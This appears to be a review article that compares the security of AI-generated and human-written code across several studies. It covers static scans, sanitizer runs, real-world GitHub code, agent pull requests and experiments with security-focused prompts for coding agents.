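The models in the main comparison were older than the ones many developers now use. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 200 functions in each language. They gave it no security instructions and took its first answer.

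| Language | Flagged, Claude | Flagged, human | Serious findings, Claude | Serious findings, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 28.0% | 15.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Java | 16.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 46.5% | 40.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| All 600 functions | 30.2% | 22.7% | 8.0% | 6.3% |

Function length probably doesn't explain the difference. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about a fifth shorter in C. Command injection accounts for part of the gap in Python, where Claude's code had 26 such findings and the human code had eight. The difference was statistically significant in Python, borderline in C and not significant in Java. Claude's code was no more likely than human code to have a serious finding in Java or C.

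These 600 functions are not a fair sample of programming work, because Improta and colleagues chose them from tasks on which at least two of the older models had produced the same kind of defect or vulnerability. Asare and colleagues selected in almost the opposite way. If Claude has weaknesses in common with the older models but not with human programmers, the 600 functions make Claude look worse than ordinary tasks would.

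Claude seems to share some of those weaknesses. The researchers selected each task for a particular kind of problem, and Claude's code had at least one problem of that kind on 62.8 per cent of the tasks. Most of these problems were ordinary defects rather than vulnerabilities. The researchers say the rates don't apply to the original collection of functions.

The tasks were also unusually hard for people. Semgrep flagged 15.5 per cent of the human Python functions in this sample, against 5.6 per cent in the full collection. The test therefore gives good evidence that a 2026 model can still write less secure Python than people on difficult tasks, but not of how often that happens in everyday work. It also didn't measure how Claude would do if it could test its own code or if a developer asked for a security review.

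### Three ways of looking for flaws

The comparisons so far rely on a scanner that reads code without running it. Mahmud and colleagues used several methods on the same C++ programs and got conflicting answers. They took 851 problems from programming competitions and gathered up to two human solutions for each. They also used three publicly downloadable models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder, to solve each problem three times.

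They used three methods. They ran the same kind of scan, called static analysis. They also ran the programs with sanitizers, extra checks that report errors such as overflows as they happen. The third method was the search with ESBMC, which considers all possible inputs but follows each loop for only a limited number of steps.

| Method | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Odds for AI relative to human |
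|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (cppcheck) | 38% | 45% | 0.68 |
| Running with sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| ESBMC, where it reached a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% | 0.75 |

The odds ratios in the last column adjust for the fact that several programs solve the same task. The static analysis ratios also adjust for program length, and the sanitizer ratios for the share of tests each program passed. A ratio above 1 means that AI programs were more likely to have a flaw than human ones. AI code looks more secure under two of the methods and less secure under the third.

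The sanitizer result is the most convincing of the three because it comes from errors that really occurred. Most cppcheck findings were about code quality, such as unused variables, and had little to do with security. ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40 per cent of the programs, and many of its findings involve inputs that the competition rules exclude. One program, for example, failed only if the number of items was −2,147,483,648.

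In a programming competition, competitors can reasonably skip checking for a negative number of items, because the organisers promise never to supply one. The same program would be riskier on a website, where an attacker can send any number. Competition programs are therefore limited evidence of whether AI or humans would write safer code for the public internet.

The comparison also favoured the human programs, because they were solutions the competitions had accepted, while the AI programs were first attempts. Among programs that ran at least one test, 75 per cent of the human ones passed every test, compared with 19 per cent of the AI ones.

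The result reverses if we count only programs that passed all their tests, as Egli and Balebako recommend. Sanitizers found errors in 14 of 764 AI programs (1.8 per cent) and 27 of 748 human programs (3.6 per cent). A developer would be much more likely to keep these programs than ones that fail. But this comparison isn't fair either, because the problems the models solved were probably easier, and overflow may be less of a danger in easier problems. A better test would have models and people work on the same problems until their programs passed, then compare their solutions to each problem.

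### AI code that developers have kept

Developers have usually reviewed or edited the code in a finished project. This code matters more than a model's unedited output to someone deciding how carefully to read a colleague's project, but researchers studying it first have to work out which parts an AI wrote.

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments in which developers said a tool such as ChatGPT had written the code. They used rules and a language model to discard misleading comments, then matched each remaining comment to the function or file it described. They checked two samples by hand and found that 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were AI-generated.

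For each piece of AI code, the researchers looked for up to two human-written pieces of similar length, in the same language and project. They chose human code from before the first sign of AI use in that project. They matched 36,855 functions and other small units of AI code, and 7,471 files. Then they scanned everything with CodeQL, a tool that looks for both security problems and ordinary defects.

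The AI code had 10.04 alerts per thousand lines, compared with 13.56 for human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.520. The human code also contained more passwords and other secrets.

Much of the overall difference comes from unused code, which caused 51.0 per cent of the alerts in human code and 44.6 per cent of those in AI code. Without those alerts, the rates fall to about 6.6 per thousand lines for human code and 5.6 for AI code, which reduces the advantage of AI code from 26 per cent to 16 per cent.

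The average also hides differences between languages. AI code had more high-risk alerts per line than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. Improta and colleagues found the reverse for C, Java and Python when they examined serious flaws in unedited output from older models. Developers may have rejected or repaired the worst Python and Java suggestions. But the two studies used different scanners and code, so the conflict doesn't show that human review made the difference.

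Developers who label their AI code may be unusually careful, which would make AI code look safer. The human code is also older and may follow practices the same developers have since abandoned. Matching by project and length doesn't remove either problem.

A comparison without matching could be much more misleading, because developers don't give AI a random share of the work. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detector to label code in 1,000 leading GitHub projects. It found AI code mostly in tests, documentation and other routine work, while people wrote most of the core logic and the most security-critical settings. A test file that never runs on a public server can be vulnerable in fewer ways than a login system. Even so, some types of weakness were more common in the AI code, and nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects.

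Some large studies of AI code on GitHub don't report how often human-written code is vulnerable. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, studied files that developers had attributed to AI tools and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9 per cent of them. Depending on the tool, 16 to 19 per cent of the Python files and 3 to 7 per cent of the TypeScript files were vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites the remaining 12.1 per cent in a sentence about Python, but that figure is the rate for files in all languages.

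Pull requests by AI agents are useful to study because the account that opened them often shows that an agent wrote the code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examines 675 that dealt with security, drawn from more than 33,000. Some introduced new weaknesses, including injection flaws and file paths that lead out of the intended folder. Agents, like people, can therefore add vulnerabilities even while working on security. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) has a more useful design because it compares 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, but it measures bugs in general rather than vulnerabilities.

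### What a security instruction changes

Most of these comparisons used models that had received no instructions about security. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested how much difference such instructions make when an agent builds a whole web application. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5, worked from 100 descriptions of applications, from a page that greets visitors by name to systems with several kinds of user. The two agents built each application twice, once from the description alone and once with an extra paragraph about security.

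The extra paragraph contained specific security instructions. Among other things, the agent had to use parameterised queries, hash passwords with bcrypt or a similar method, protect against CSRF, and let users change only their own data. These instructions would have covered both the sign-up query that lets a visitor become an administrator and the profile that anyone can edit.

Andročec scanned all 400 applications with the same tools, which reported 6,721 findings, excluding likely false alarms. With the security paragraph, the average number of findings per application fell from about 20 to between 13 and 14. Adjusted for the type of application, the reduction was 35 per cent (95 per cent interval 29 to 40 per cent), and it was similar for both agents. Most of the improvement came from routine protections, such as safer cookie settings and headers that make a browser block certain attacks.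 In the code the agents wrote themselves, serious findings fell from 103 to 54.

The same paragraph increased another kind of risk, which comes from the ready-made packages that applications depend on. The number of packages each application listed roughly doubled, from about three to more than six. The number of serious advisories (public warnings about known vulnerabilities in these packages) affecting the applications rose from 198 to 344.

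Some of the new packages were unnecessary. In 38 pairs of applications that needed no user accounts, the agents included a login or session package in 36 of the applications built with the security paragraph and 17 of those built without it. The agents seem to have treated the instruction to "hash passwords" as a request for a password system.

Others were necessary, but the agent could have chosen a safer package. For example, bcrypt carried serious advisories because of the tools that install it, while a similar package, bcryptjs, had none. The 12 applications that used only alternatives like bcryptjs for their new security features had no serious advisories, while the 67 that used at least one heavier package like bcrypt averaged 5.1 each. Andročec noticed this pattern after the experiment and didn't assign the packages at random, but it suggests that developers should tell the agent which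 package to use as well as which protection to add.

More advisories don't necessarily mean that an attacker can exploit an application in more ways, because the application may never use the vulnerable part of a package. The number of advisories per package hardly changed. Andročec did not confirm that the other findings were exploitable.

The experiment had no human-written applications, so it can't show whether either version was safer than a person's. It does show that the wording of a prompt can change the number of findings by a third, more than some of the differences between human and AI code. Freelancers also stored passwords much more securely when Yardim and colleagues asked them to. Comparing a model that was given a security paragraph with a person who wasn't would therefore favour the model, even if both would respond equally well to the same request.

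Results for new applications may not carry over to work on existing ones, where somebody has already chosen the packages and settings. Andročec cites a test called SusVibes, in which agents added features to real projects. Only 11.8 per cent of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem. In another test, BaxBench, attackers could exploit roughly half of the working server programs the models wrote. A general reminder about security helped only models that reason before answering.

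### Where the belief holds

The evidence supports the belief under some conditions and contradicts it under others:

| AI code | Compared with human code |
|---|---|
| Java functions by older models, with no security instruction | Less secure |
| Python functions by older models, with no security instruction | Less secure for two models, about equal for Qwen |
| C functions by older models, with no security instruction | Fewer serious flaws per function, perhaps not per line |
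| C++ competition programs by three downloadable models | More errors when run, fewer findings under the other methods |
| Labelled AI code that developers kept in their projects | Fewer alerts in total, equally many high-risk ones |
| Functions by Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that older models found difficult | Less secure in Python, no clear difference in Java or C |
| Web applications by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with or without a security instruction | Untested, because Andročec had no human versions |

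The results here give little support to the general belief that AI-written code is more secure than human-written code, but they don't all fit the belief that it is less secure either. The results most favourable to AI come from C functions and from code that developers had already chosen to keep, and both sets of results have plausible explanations other than AI writing more secure code.

None of these studies had a current agent and professional developers build the same application with the same security instructions and time for testing. Jost and colleagues had 53 freelancers build a small website without AI, so a similar study could also have an agent build the site alone. The researchers would need to attack the finished applications as well as scan them, and to report results separately by developers' level of security knowledge.

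That last step matters because the people in the table were mostly authors of public projects and successful competitors. A beginner who thinks an assistant writes safer code than she would is making a different comparison, and she may well be right.
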